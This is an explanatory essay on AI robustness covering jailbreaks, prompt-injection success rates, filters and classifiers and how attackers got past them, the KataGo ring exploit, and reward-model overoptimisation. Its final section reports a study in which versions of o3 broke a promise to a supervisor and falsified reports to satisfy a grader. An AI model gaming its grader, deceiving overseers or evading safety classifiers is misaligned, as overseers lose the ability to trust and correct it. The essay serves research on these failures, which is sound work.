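Longer reasoning helped much less with harmful requests. An attacking language model that could rewrite a request after each refusal succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the task. A rewritten request often asks for information that also has legitimate uses, so answering it may not break any rule. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the clearest gains came from tasks with an exact rule, which refusing dangerous requests rarely has.

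People found o1-preview harder to attack when it reasoned for longer. Forty testers, who did not know which of five reasoning levels they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between hardly differed, at 15.6 to 16.8 attempts. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

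*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in 12 open models. When the limit on reasoning rose from 100 tokens to 16,000, QwQ-32B ignored about 75% of hidden instructions, up from about 35%, and kept a secret key in about 80% of attacks, up from about 60%. But Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every limit.

These results count only the final answer. If an attacker can read the reasoning, a longer text gives the model more chances to reveal something. Suppose each token has at least a probability p of revealing forbidden content, given that nothing has slipped out before. The probability that this happens somewhere in L tokens is then at least

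1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If the chance of failure at each token is p = 0.0001, the chance of at least one failure is 1% over 100 tokens and about 80% over 16,000. In one model, the share of cases in which the reasoning stayed free of an attacker's instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the reasoning grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens. How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. A password is just as useful to an attacker if it leaks in the reasoning instead of the answer, but an instruction that appears in the reasoning may do no harm if the model doesn't follow it.

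Reasoning also depends on how well the model understands the attacked input. In the OpenAI experiments, altered images fooled a version of o1 46% of the time, and the highest reasoning level reduced this only to 39%. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that extra computation helps mainly when training has already made a model somewhat robust to the kind of input it faces. They told three models that describe images to ignore any text in the picture, then optimised alterations to make the models repeat it. The instruction made the model with the most adversarial training harder to attack, raising the attacker's loss after 100 steps from 13.5 to 21.2. For the model with no adversarial training, the loss fell from 6.4 to 2.9. In another model, longer reasoning added little robustness until the researchers had trained its image-processing part on attacks.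 KataGo's search is limited in a similar way because it relies on a network that misjudges the positions being searched.

A more basic objection is that models may hardly use their reasoning to decide whether to refuse. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, trained a simple detector on the activations at the first reasoning token in four open models. Given one request that the model later refused and one that it later answered, the detector ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time. The researchers also cut the reasoning short after its first fifth and sampled eight answers. If q is the share of refusals among them, the measure

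4q(1 − q)

is 1 for an even split and 0 when all the answers agree. Its average was already below 0.2, about the value for a split of 95 to 5.

Early predictability is weak evidence on its own, because many requests are easy to judge immediately. Comparing the models with reasoning on and off gives stronger evidence. For 70% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the model and the kind of prompt, the usual outcome was the same either way. Where it changed, reasoning made three of the models answer more requests, both harmful and harmless, and made GPT-OSS-20B refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds, and forcing the models to reason for longer did not help. Safety methods meant to encourage deliberation either had little effect or reduced harmful answers by making models refuse more harmless requests as well.

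### Filters for unlikely text

In 2023, Alon and Kamfonas proposed a defence based on the fact that adversarial suffixes look like gibberish. A language model can measure how unlikely a text is by its perplexity,

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where n is the number of tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. If it gives each a probability of one in 5,000, the perplexity is 5,000. The filter blocks prompts above some threshold. A low threshold may also block unusual but harmless text, and no threshold will stop a jailbreak in fluent English.

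Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested such a filter on 50 harmful requests. When GCG optimised its suffixes against the unprotected model, the filter raised Llama 3's refusal rate from 34% to 82%. A stronger search against the model and filter together reduced the refusal rate to zero. The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases, which tends to overstate an attack's success. The filter helps against an attacker who does not know about it, but offers little protection against one who can optimise against the whole system.

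### What a certified bound guarantees

Chen and colleagues also tested defences that randomly change the input before the model reads it. Under the same strong attack, models with these defences still refused 62% to 88% of the requests. They do not take this as proof of robustness, because randomness can make successful suffixes harder to find without removing them. A certified bound, by contrast, is a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed, however the attacker searches.

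Their bounds apply to a detector that scores a request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The defender makes many copies of the request x, masks each token in each copy with probability β, runs the detector on every copy, and averages the scores to get g(x). If g(x) is at least a threshold τ, the system treats the request as harmful.

Suppose an attacker replaces d tokens to produce x′. With probability βᵈ, the masks cover all d of them, and the attacker's changes are then invisible to the detector. All other copies together can contribute at most 1 − βᵈ to the original score, so the attacked request must keep at least the rest:

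g(x′) ≥ g(x) − (1 − βᵈ)

With β = 0.25 and g(x) = 0.9999, the score is guaranteed to be at least 0.00014 after six tokens are replaced. With seven, the lower bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

Such small scores are useful only because Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, so the system treats a request as harmful if about one in 22,000 of its masked copies looks harmful. They chose this threshold by testing harmless prompts, but did not separately measure how often it would flag harmless requests in general use. In one set of tests, raising the threshold to 0.1 reduced the average guarantee to zero. They also used a million random copies to estimate each request's score, which would take far too much computation for an ordinary chat service.

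The guarantees are modest. With random replacement instead of masking, a detector based on GPT-4o tolerated an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in a request. For suffix attacks, the researchers added padding at the end and randomised everything after the first ten tokens. A Llama 3 detector then tolerated an average of 6.41 replaced tokens in the randomised part. This does not mean that it can withstand every added six-token suffix, and GCG suffixes usually have 20 tokens.

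With enough randomisation, the guarantee can cover suffixes of any length. At β = 1, the detector receives only the fixed opening, so nothing added later can change its verdict. But added words can change what a request means. If the suffix is an instruction to refuse and explain the danger, a harmful request becomes harmless, yet the detector is still guaranteed to flag it. The detector would also miss a harmful request that follows an innocent opening. Chen and colleagues estimated that changing about three well-chosen tokens was enough, on average, to remove the harmful meaning of their test requests. A guarantee that covers many more changes anywhere in such a request must therefore include some inputs for which the verdict is wrong.

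### Classifiers around the model

Developers can also leave the model as it is and have separate classifiers check its conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one such system from Anthropic. The classifiers learn from artificial examples, which are generated using a written list of permitted and forbidden content called a constitution. One classifier checks the user's request, and another checks the answer as the model writes it. The first version added 23% to the cost of running the model and refused 0.38% of real traffic.

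Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers could get past these classifiers when the harmful content was hard to recognise from the request or the answer alone. These attacks also made the model less capable. On a test of difficult science questions, two of them cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3% respectively. Other attacks might weaken the model less.

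The researchers replaced the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. Testers looked for universal jailbreaks, defined here as single methods that get detailed answers to most of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and two in 226,000 to the new one. At the old system's rate, they would have found about four in 226,000 queries, so the difference could be chance.

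The new classifier cost about 50% more to run than the old pair. To save money, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front, which passed on only about 10% of conversations to the larger one. They then added linear probes, which compute a score

σ(w · a + b)

from the activations a that the chat model has already produced. Here w and b are learned, and σ converts the result to a probability. This costs almost nothing, and it can exploit the fact that a model's activations may still register harm while the model complies.

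The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single large classifier, and it flagged 0.05% of conversations in a trial on real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as those of an unprotected model. This is strong evidence that the system resists most attackers, but a determined expert might still break it. The version without probes also passed its organised test by this measure, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools.

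### Current models and the systems around them

A system with such classifiers can be much more robust than the model inside it. When the classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a cybersecurity task, the task is sent to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 therefore scores about the same as Opus 4.8 on tests of cyber skills, while the same model without these safeguards scores far higher. An attacker who gets past the classifiers could use Fable 5's full cyber skills.

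Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. It deliberately set that model's cyber classifiers to block some harmless and borderline uses, though they make fewer such mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, automated attacks got some harmful answers from the earlier Fable 5. These findings are compatible because the study tested a different version and covered ten categories of harm, while Anthropic's statement concerns only jailbreaks of critical severity. People also disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced one shortly after Fable 5's launch and Anthropic denied it was real.

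OpenAI also combines refusals by the model, classifiers around it and later detection of misuse. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly improved the surrounding system, with classifiers that read the model's activations. For GPT-6 Astra, it also trained the model itself to resist jailbreaks, and credits this training for Astra's higher refusal rate in cyber tests.

Repeated attempts can also raise an attacker's chance of success. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 with hidden instructions while the model operated a computer through its screen. Without extra safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on a single attempt. Within 200 attempts, 78.6% succeeded without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, about 86% of attacks would have succeeded within ten attempts, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others. In a restricted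 coding environment, all 200 attempts failed even without the safeguards.

Newer models do better on such tests. The Decoder reports that hidden instructions failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios Anthropic tested. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

Outside testers have found that protection varies widely by subject. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes a model that testers jailbroke in about five hours for biological misuse and in about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The speaker attributes the difference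 to developers' investment in protecting against a few kinds of misuse.

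## Whether these failures show concepts unlike human ones

The case for nonhuman concepts starts with evidence that a system fails systematically on inputs that people handle well, and that other systems fail in the same way. The inference is that the system uses a concept that matches the human one on ordinary inputs but differs from it elsewhere. For KataGo this would be the concept of a safe group of stones, and for a chat model the concept of a harmful request.

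### Testing each step

People clearly do better than KataGo on rings, since novices beat the adversary that beats KataGo. It is less certain that people do better on suffixes, because nobody has searched for strings that work on a person. Even a clear difference in performance does not prove a difference in concepts. For example, a student who knows what a prime number is may still call 91 prime because they overlooked 7 × 13.

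Systematic failures are better evidence of concepts unlike human ones than isolated failures are, because they suggest that the system follows a rule. Opening the ring of stones, without changing the rest of the fight, removes KataGo's error, so the error depends on a property that people can describe. Successful adversarial suffixes share no such property and resemble each other mainly in their effect inside the model. But a system can fail systematically while using the right concept. For example, an eight-digit calculator adds correctly but gets every sum that needs nine digits wrong.

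All four independently trained Go programs that Wu tested misjudge rings, and so does the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built. An accident in one training run cannot explain this. But all these programs learned by self-play and use a similar search, so they are weaker evidence about neural networks in general. Let S be the hypothesis that self-play produces the mistake, and N the hypothesis that almost any neural network would make it. Both predict that a self-play program will fail, so

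P(n self-play programs fail | S) / P(n self-play programs fail | N) ≈ 1

however large n is. Forty more programs of this kind would not help to decide between S and N, but one strong network trained in another way might.

Developers also train language models on overlapping collections of internet text, build them with variants of the same network design, and use similar examples to teach them to refuse. Any of these similarities could explain a suffix that worked on every model. But many suffixes do not transfer even between two sizes of Llama 2, so most of them probably exploit details of a particular model, which makes them poor evidence for a concept that language models share and people lack.

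### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

A system may fail because it uses a different concept than humans do, because it computes the right concept badly, because another signal overrides a correct judgement, or because it was trained on too few relevant examples. These explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Correct judgement inside the system during the failure | Effect of more computation | Effect of further training |
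|---|---|---|---|
| Different concept | Absent, and another quantity predicts the errors | Errors persist or grow | Fixes familiar cases but not new kinds |
| Right concept, computed badly | Partly formed | Errors shrink | Helps if the system has room for a longer calculation |
| Right concept, overridden | Present | Little, unless it weakens the other signal | Works if it ties the judgement more firmly to the action |
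| Missing examples | Absent | Little | A moderate number of examples also fixes new kinds |

Image classifiers that learned non-robust features are the best-supported case of concepts unlike human ones, because the patterns that misled them also predicted the right labels on ordinary photographs.

The explanations can also combine. A system may have learned the wrong concept because it had too few examples, in which case adding a few more later may not be enough to replace that concept.

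### The ring of stones

Two results count against the explanation that KataGo's network has the right concept but lacks the capacity to compute it. If that were the problem, the network's errors should depend on the size of the fight, but opening a ring removes the error while leaving the fight just as large. The transformer also misjudged a ring on an 11-by-11 board, where the calculation is much shorter.

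A stricter test would vary the number of layers in the network. If the network uses Wu's running sum, adding layers could make it judge the ring less accurately, whereas more layers would help if it counts correctly but stops too early. Nobody seems to have published this comparison.

KataGo still lost to new kinds of ring after its developers added ring positions to its training, so missing examples cannot be the whole explanation unless the network needs examples of nearly every kind. Another possibility is that the network judges the ring correctly somewhere but then overrides that judgement. No one has reported finding such a judgement in the network. Researchers could look for one by training a simple detector on the network's activations and testing it on kinds of ring it had not seen.

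A different concept therefore best explains the ring failure in the network, which seems to have a slightly wrong notion of safety. This explanation fits the whole program less well, because KataGo's search plays out moves on a simulated board that applies the exact rule of capture, and with enough visits it often corrects the network. The program as a whole has the right rule but often cannot look far enough ahead to apply it.

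### Harm and refusal under a suffix

For chat models, the best-supported explanation is that an adversarial suffix overrides the model's recognition that a request is harmful. The activations at the end of a request mainly reflect whether it is harmful, while those just before the reply, where a suffix has its strongest known effect, mainly reflect whether the model will refuse. A suffix can therefore prevent a refusal even if the model still represents the request as harmful elsewhere.

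Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested this separation on 15 open models. They built a harm score from each model's activations, then took the prompts that one model, A, refused and another, B, answered, or the reverse. Let π_AB be the probability that A's score is higher for a prompt that A refused than for one that A answered, and let π_BA be the same for B. Their measure is

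Π = π_AB + π_BA − 1

If both scores depend only on the prompt, A's success at predicting its own refusals exactly cancels B's failure. For example, probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 give Π = 0. If each score follows its own model's decisions, the probabilities might be 0.7 and 0.6, which give Π = 0.3.

The median was 0.04 for scores taken at the end of the request and 0.23 for scores taken just before the reply, compared with 0.45 for the models' own probabilities of opening with a refusal. The signal at the end of the request is therefore nearly the same function of the prompt in different models and depends very little on whether a particular model will refuse.

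Work on training also suggests that a model's harmfulness signal is separate from its refusal signal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, who first distinguished the two, found that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions left its harmfulness signal largely unchanged. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) reports that even very large increases in the harmfulness signal do not produce a refusal if the parts of the network that carry the refusal signal are missing.

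In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) tested which information a model uses when deciding whether to refuse. The main experiment copied progressively larger parts of the representation of moral content in OLMo-3, an open model, from one request to a matched one. Copying larger parts changed the model's moral judgements more, but it changed refusals no more than copying a single direction for harm did. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and left moral judgement almost unchanged. However, the copying experiment used only 42 pairs of requests in one model, and a similar test on Llama 3.1 suggested that its refusals draw on moral content more broadly.

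Some other jailbreaks do lower the harm signal. *HARC* compares three attacks without optimised suffixes. Asking the model to play a persona lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Having another model reword the request lowered the harm signal, and hiding the request in code lowered both. While the model was writing its answer, the harm signal was strong in the first two cases and returned more weakly in the third. The rewording attack succeeded even though it raised the refusal signal, so these signals are imperfect measures of what the model will do.

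If the model detects harm but fails to act on it, connecting its internal signals for harm and refusal should help. *HARC* describes training that makes this connection, both before and during the answer. The average success rate of four attacks fell by a factor of about 4.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and 4.8 in Qwen 2.5 7B. The training also included ordinary examples of refusal, which may account for some of the improvement.

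Other evidence counts against an override. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) reports that successful jailbreaks significantly reduced the harm signal in most of the models tested, most strongly in Vicuna 13B. But the size of the reduction did not clearly match how often each jailbreak worked, so something else must also contribute. *JailbreakLens* (2024) attributes jailbreaks mainly to a failure to register harm, though attacks differed in how far this failure extended into the later layers.

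Suffixes make the harm signal harder to measure. Researchers usually read it at the last token of the user's message, which in a suffix attack is part of the suffix. A low reading there would not prove that the model failed to detect the harm at the earlier tokens, which contain the request.

An intact harm signal also doesn't show that a model understands harm as humans do. Mishra and colleagues tested their detectors on requests reworded so that harmful ones looked innocent and innocent ones looked alarming. Latent Guard, a simple detector proposed by Zhao, Huang and colleagues, gave the harmful prompt the higher score in 65% of pairs. A classifier that only counted words and word pairs reached 75% with the same 4,000 training examples. A better detector using the model's activations reached 81%, about the same as the best classifier that saw only the text.

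Persuasive framing was an exception. When a request came with an argument that made it sound legitimate, the better detector outperformed a comparable text classifier by about 11 percentage points, with an advantage in all 15 models. The activations therefore contain some information about harm that this classifier missed, though most of the signal could reflect topic and wording. A suffix probably overrides the model's judgement of harm, but that judgement may itself differ from a person's in ways that other attacks exploit.

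### The dispute over natural abstractions

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, different learners, human and artificial, converge on the same high-level concepts. In a strong version, natural concepts act as attractors, so any good learner should end up with "tree" rather than a concept that differs from it very slightly.

In an online discussion of the KataGo attack, one participant cited the ring failure as evidence against this version. The participant argued that liberty should be a strong attractor because it is a very clear concept in a game with very simple rules. Yet KataGo seemed to have learned a close approximation that matches it almost everywhere in normal play, and weak players can exploit the difference. Another participant replied that the network had almost learned the natural concept. On this view, designers have to aim for convergence, and making a network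 robust should bring it much closer to that concept.

Wu argued that both ways of counting liberties are simple. Counting each empty point once is mathematically more elegant, but the running sum is easier to carry out. When the training data hardly distinguish the two, the network may learn one rather than the other because it is slightly easier to learn.

A simplified model shows the trade-off. Training will tend to settle on the running sum if

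ε · Δ < λ · (K_set − K_sum)

where ε is the share of games in which rings matter, Δ is the average extra prediction error in those games, K_set and K_sum measure how complex the two methods are for the network, and λ is how strongly training favours simpler methods. With ε = 0.001, which is Wu's upper estimate, and Δ = 0.2, the wrong method adds only 0.0002 to the average error.

In this model, the concept a learner finds natural depends on what it can easily compute. People can trace a chain by eye and remember where they started, so the correct count may be easier for them. This counts against the strong version of the hypothesis but is compatible with a weaker one, in which learners converge when their data distinguish the candidate concepts and the right concept does not take much more computation than the others.

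The claim that robust training will complete the concept has been fairly tested in Go, with disappointing results so far. In the nine rounds of defence, the program played 18% of its training games against ring attackers, 180 times Wu's estimate for ordinary self-play, but it still lost to new kinds of ring. The likely reason is that training penalised errors only on the rings it included. The program can avoid most of those penalties by learning a collection of exceptions for those rings, which may be easier than learning a correct general method. Training on a much wider range of rings might still succeed, but the experiments do not show how wide the range would have to be.

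The dispute is the same whether the network miscounts liberties or eyes. One participant thought KataGo had learned a flawed version of the principle that a group with two eyes is alive.

### Human concepts inside AlphaZero, and new ones

Adversarial attacks give a biased sample of what a network has learned, because attackers look only for failures. Studies of AlphaZero's chess network give a broader view. AlphaZero trained only on games against itself, so any human concepts in its network did not come from human games.

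McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts ranging from passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) to king safety. For each concept they trained a simple detector, which predicts the concept's value c from the network's activations z:

c ≈ w · z + b

Here w and b are learned, and most of the entries in w are zero. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the network's board input, so the network had computed something relevant to them. Early in training, AlphaZero's evaluations depended mainly on the number and value of the pieces. King safety and mobility became important relatively late. Concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, though neither run followed the history of human play.

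This is good evidence for some convergence between people and self-taught programs. But the detectors show only correlations, and they usually could not reconstruct a concept completely. Such tests would also easily fail to distinguish a human concept from a near copy. If a running sum and the true number of liberties differ in only 0.1% of games, a detector for the true number could look almost perfect on ordinary games even if the network computed the running sum.

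Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that can help another player or program solve a task. For each candidate they looked for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values,

min ‖v‖₁

subject to constraints that describe the concept, using both AlphaZero's network and its search. They kept a candidate only if it helped to teach another program and contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones.

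The researchers then showed four top grandmasters positions illustrating the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four found AlphaZero's moves more often afterwards. In one example position, most players would capture with a rook on the king's side. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which the researchers describe as the only plan that keeps its advantage. Many of the new concepts combined familiar ideas in ways that go against traditional principles.

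A concept can therefore be new to people and still be one they can learn. The study cannot show how common such concepts are, because it discarded candidates that did not help to teach another program and tested the rest on only four exceptional players. It also looked for knowledge that improves play, whereas the ring error makes KataGo play worse. The error therefore departs from human concepts in a different way, although people have learned to understand and exploit it too.

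### How far single neurons are understandable

If networks generally used concepts foreign to people, their smallest parts, neurons, might be hard to describe. Many researchers thought they were, because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One well-known neuron in an image network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable. When positive and negative activations are counted separately, about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

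Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron that began by detecting "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Someone who saw only its final behaviour might think it mixed unrelated things, but its history shows that each job grew out of an earlier one. Cammarata also argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the confusing neurons in an early image network. If that is right, the proposal that superposition causes adversarial images loses some support.

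*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the essay's technical companion, describes neurons as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. But understanding single neurons does not amount to understanding a whole calculation. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active for each token to keep the rise in its prediction error within 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. This does not test the 90% figure, which concerns what each neuron does.

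Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates neurons and what neurons add to a model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name John both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. People do not usually group those two together, but they can easily see what the neuron does.

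These findings make it less likely that language models consist mostly of concepts that people cannot understand. They are weaker evidence about adversarial inputs, because a neuron with one clear function on ordinary text may do something else when a suffix activates an unusual combination of neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that researchers began studying networks in this way partly to explain unexpected behaviour in new situations. The choice of test prompts matters a great deal for that purpose.

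Neurons can also help show whether a model has lost a concept or only stopped acting on it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so someone who looked only at the models' answers could have concluded that it was gone.

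## What the failures imply for aligning stronger AI

Aligning an AI system means getting it to pursue the aims its developers and users intend. More capable systems may keep weaknesses like KataGo's, and so may AI models that judge and train other models. The values an AI learns may also match the intended ones only on familiar inputs.

### Capability without robustness

KataGo was already far stronger than any professional when an amateur beat it. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is evidence against many people's expectation that adversarial inputs would stop working once AI systems became capable enough. The paper concludes that worst-case performance is lagging behind average-case performance. At the time, it advised against using AI wherever attackers have a reason to interfere, and urged serious caution wherever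 a failure could endanger people.

Even without an attacker, a clean record in testing guarantees less than it seems to. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, considers this problem in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Suppose a system behaves acceptably in all of n tests and then takes m actions in real use. Assume that the chance of acceptable behaviour is the same every time, and that before the tests every value of that chance seemed equally likely. The probability of at least one unacceptable action in use is then

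m / (n + m + 1)

If all failure rates are considered equally likely before testing, a system that passes a million tests without a failure has about a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in its next thousand actions, 50% in its next million and 99.9% in its next billion. The calculation also assumes that real inputs resemble the test inputs, which is false once somebody searches for failures. KataGo had played tens of millions of games against itself before an attacker beat it 97% of the time.

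The best reply is that robustness improves with effort, and that safety depends on the safeguards around a system as well as the system itself. Retraining made KataGo harder to attack, and classifiers have made some jailbreaks very hard to find. FAR.AI, which Gleave heads, recommends using several independent checks of different kinds in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. The true figure will usually be higher, because attacks often transfer between models and an attacker can optimise against all the checks at once.

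Making a model more robust can also make it less accurate. DensePure, a leading image classifier with certified bounds in 2022, classified 84% of ordinary images correctly, a level undefended networks had reached four years earlier.

The reply is fairly convincing for chat models that face human attackers, who have limited time and may be detected. It is weaker when the attacker is a training process, which can make millions of attempts that no one regards as attacks.

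### Learned judges as targets of optimisation

Developers often train a chat model using a reward model, a second model that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores new answers. They adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher. This is in effect a search for high-scoring answers, and it favors an answer that scores well by mistake as much as one that deserves its score. The researchers who attacked KataGo had to set up a search for its errors, whereas ordinary training already acts as a search for the reward model's errors. FAR.AI notes that reward models for text give high scores to some gibberish, much as a gibberish suffix can make a chat model comply.

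Selecting the best of several answers shows the problem in its simplest form. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 fools the judge into giving it top marks, though its true quality is only average. The judge scores all other answers correctly. If the chat model writes N answers and the judge picks the highest-scored one, the chance that a fooling answer wins is

1 − 0.999ᴺ

To see how this affects quality, suppose also that the true quality of genuine answers is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

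| Answers to choose from | Chance that a fooling answer wins | Average quality with a perfect judge | Average quality with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.54 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 2.51 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.24 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 3.85 | 0.00 |

This judge is right about 99.9% of answers and would score very well on an ordinary test. Having it choose from 100 answers instead of 10 improves the result. But with 10,000, it nearly always picks an answer that fools it, and the result is no better than an answer chosen at random.

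FAR.AI rated several alignment methods by how well a system could exploit its judge and how much it would gain by doing so. It rated the risk highest for training on a learned reward model and for methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a judge decides. It rated the risk lower for imitating human examples, since fooling a judge then brings no reward, and for tools that only check a finished system. But if developers keep adjusting a system until it passes the check, they may select a system that fools the check. These ratings are subjective, but the reasoning behind them follows from the worked example.

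People can also correct the judge by reviewing the highest-scoring answers, marking the bad ones, and retraining the judge on them. Exploitation then mainly increases the amount of human feedback developers need. FAR.AI also suggests periodically returning the main system to an earlier version and training it again with the improved judge, so that the judge only has to avoid being fooled repeatedly by the same trick.

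Correcting bad answers is the strongest response to the problem, and it works as long as people can recognise them. Sometimes they can't, even in simple tasks. In one case that FAR.AI mentions, training produced a system that appeared to grasp an object without doing so. Correction will be least reliable on work too complicated for people to check, which is where they most need an AI judge.

### How much optimisation a reward model can bear

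Measuring this effect with people is hard because it would take an enormous number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models on its judgments, optimised answers to score well on the trained models, and tracked the gold score. The gold score at first rose along with the trained models' scores but fell with more optimisation, which they call overoptimisation.

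For best-of-N selection, they fitted the gain in gold score with

R = d(α − βd), where d = √K

K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised answers and the original model's answers, and α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). For best-of-N selection, the usual formula for K is ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 for 10 answers and 5.9 for 1,000.

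Developers often limit K during training to prevent overoptimisation. This helps but does not rule out exploitation. In the worked example, choosing from 10 answers has a K of 1.4 and fools the judge 1% of the time. A model trained directly towards the judge's error could fool it about 29% of the time with the same K.

The right limit depends on how much the judge has learned. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified setting the true gain cannot exceed

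σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, σ is the spread in the true quality of answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K is well above ln(pM), further optimisation can bring little true improvement and may do harm.

They tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and judges with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Each judge chose from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. As the number of comparisons grew from 600 to 300,000, the highest true gain rose roughly in line with √(ln M), which increases by only 40% over that range. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain. But both fitted far better than a straight line, so additional comparisons help less as their number grows.

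Both experiments used a model in place of people, so they show how far a learned judge departs from another model. A learned judge's errors about human values could be larger or of a different kind.

### Models that side with their grader

In these experiments, selection produces the answers that exploit the judge. A more capable model might also learn that a grader exists and act on what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, a reward-seeking model behaves exactly like one that follows their intentions.

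To separate them, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set of documents, the grader preferred some behaviour and the users or developers preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. If r₁ is how often the first copy shows the behaviour and r₂ is how often the second does, their measure is

ln( r₁ / (1 − r₁) ) − ln( r₂ / (1 − r₂) )

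A positive value means that the model tends to side with the grader.

They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish its task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when those preferences were reversed. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. On the measure above, the gap between the two conditions grew from about 0.7 to 4.2. In a second test, where the model could falsify reports, the gap also grew from small to large during training.

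The researchers also tested neutral coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 tests, the preference for the grader increased during training, while preferences between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, changed relatively little. The increase was smaller and less certain on two of the four main tests.

The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read any of the documents, so its behaviour changed because it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Such a model might look honest in any test where it expects graders to check for honesty, then behave differently elsewhere. In some transcripts, the late version acknowledged in its reasoning that the company's leaders wanted honesty, then chose what the grader would reward.

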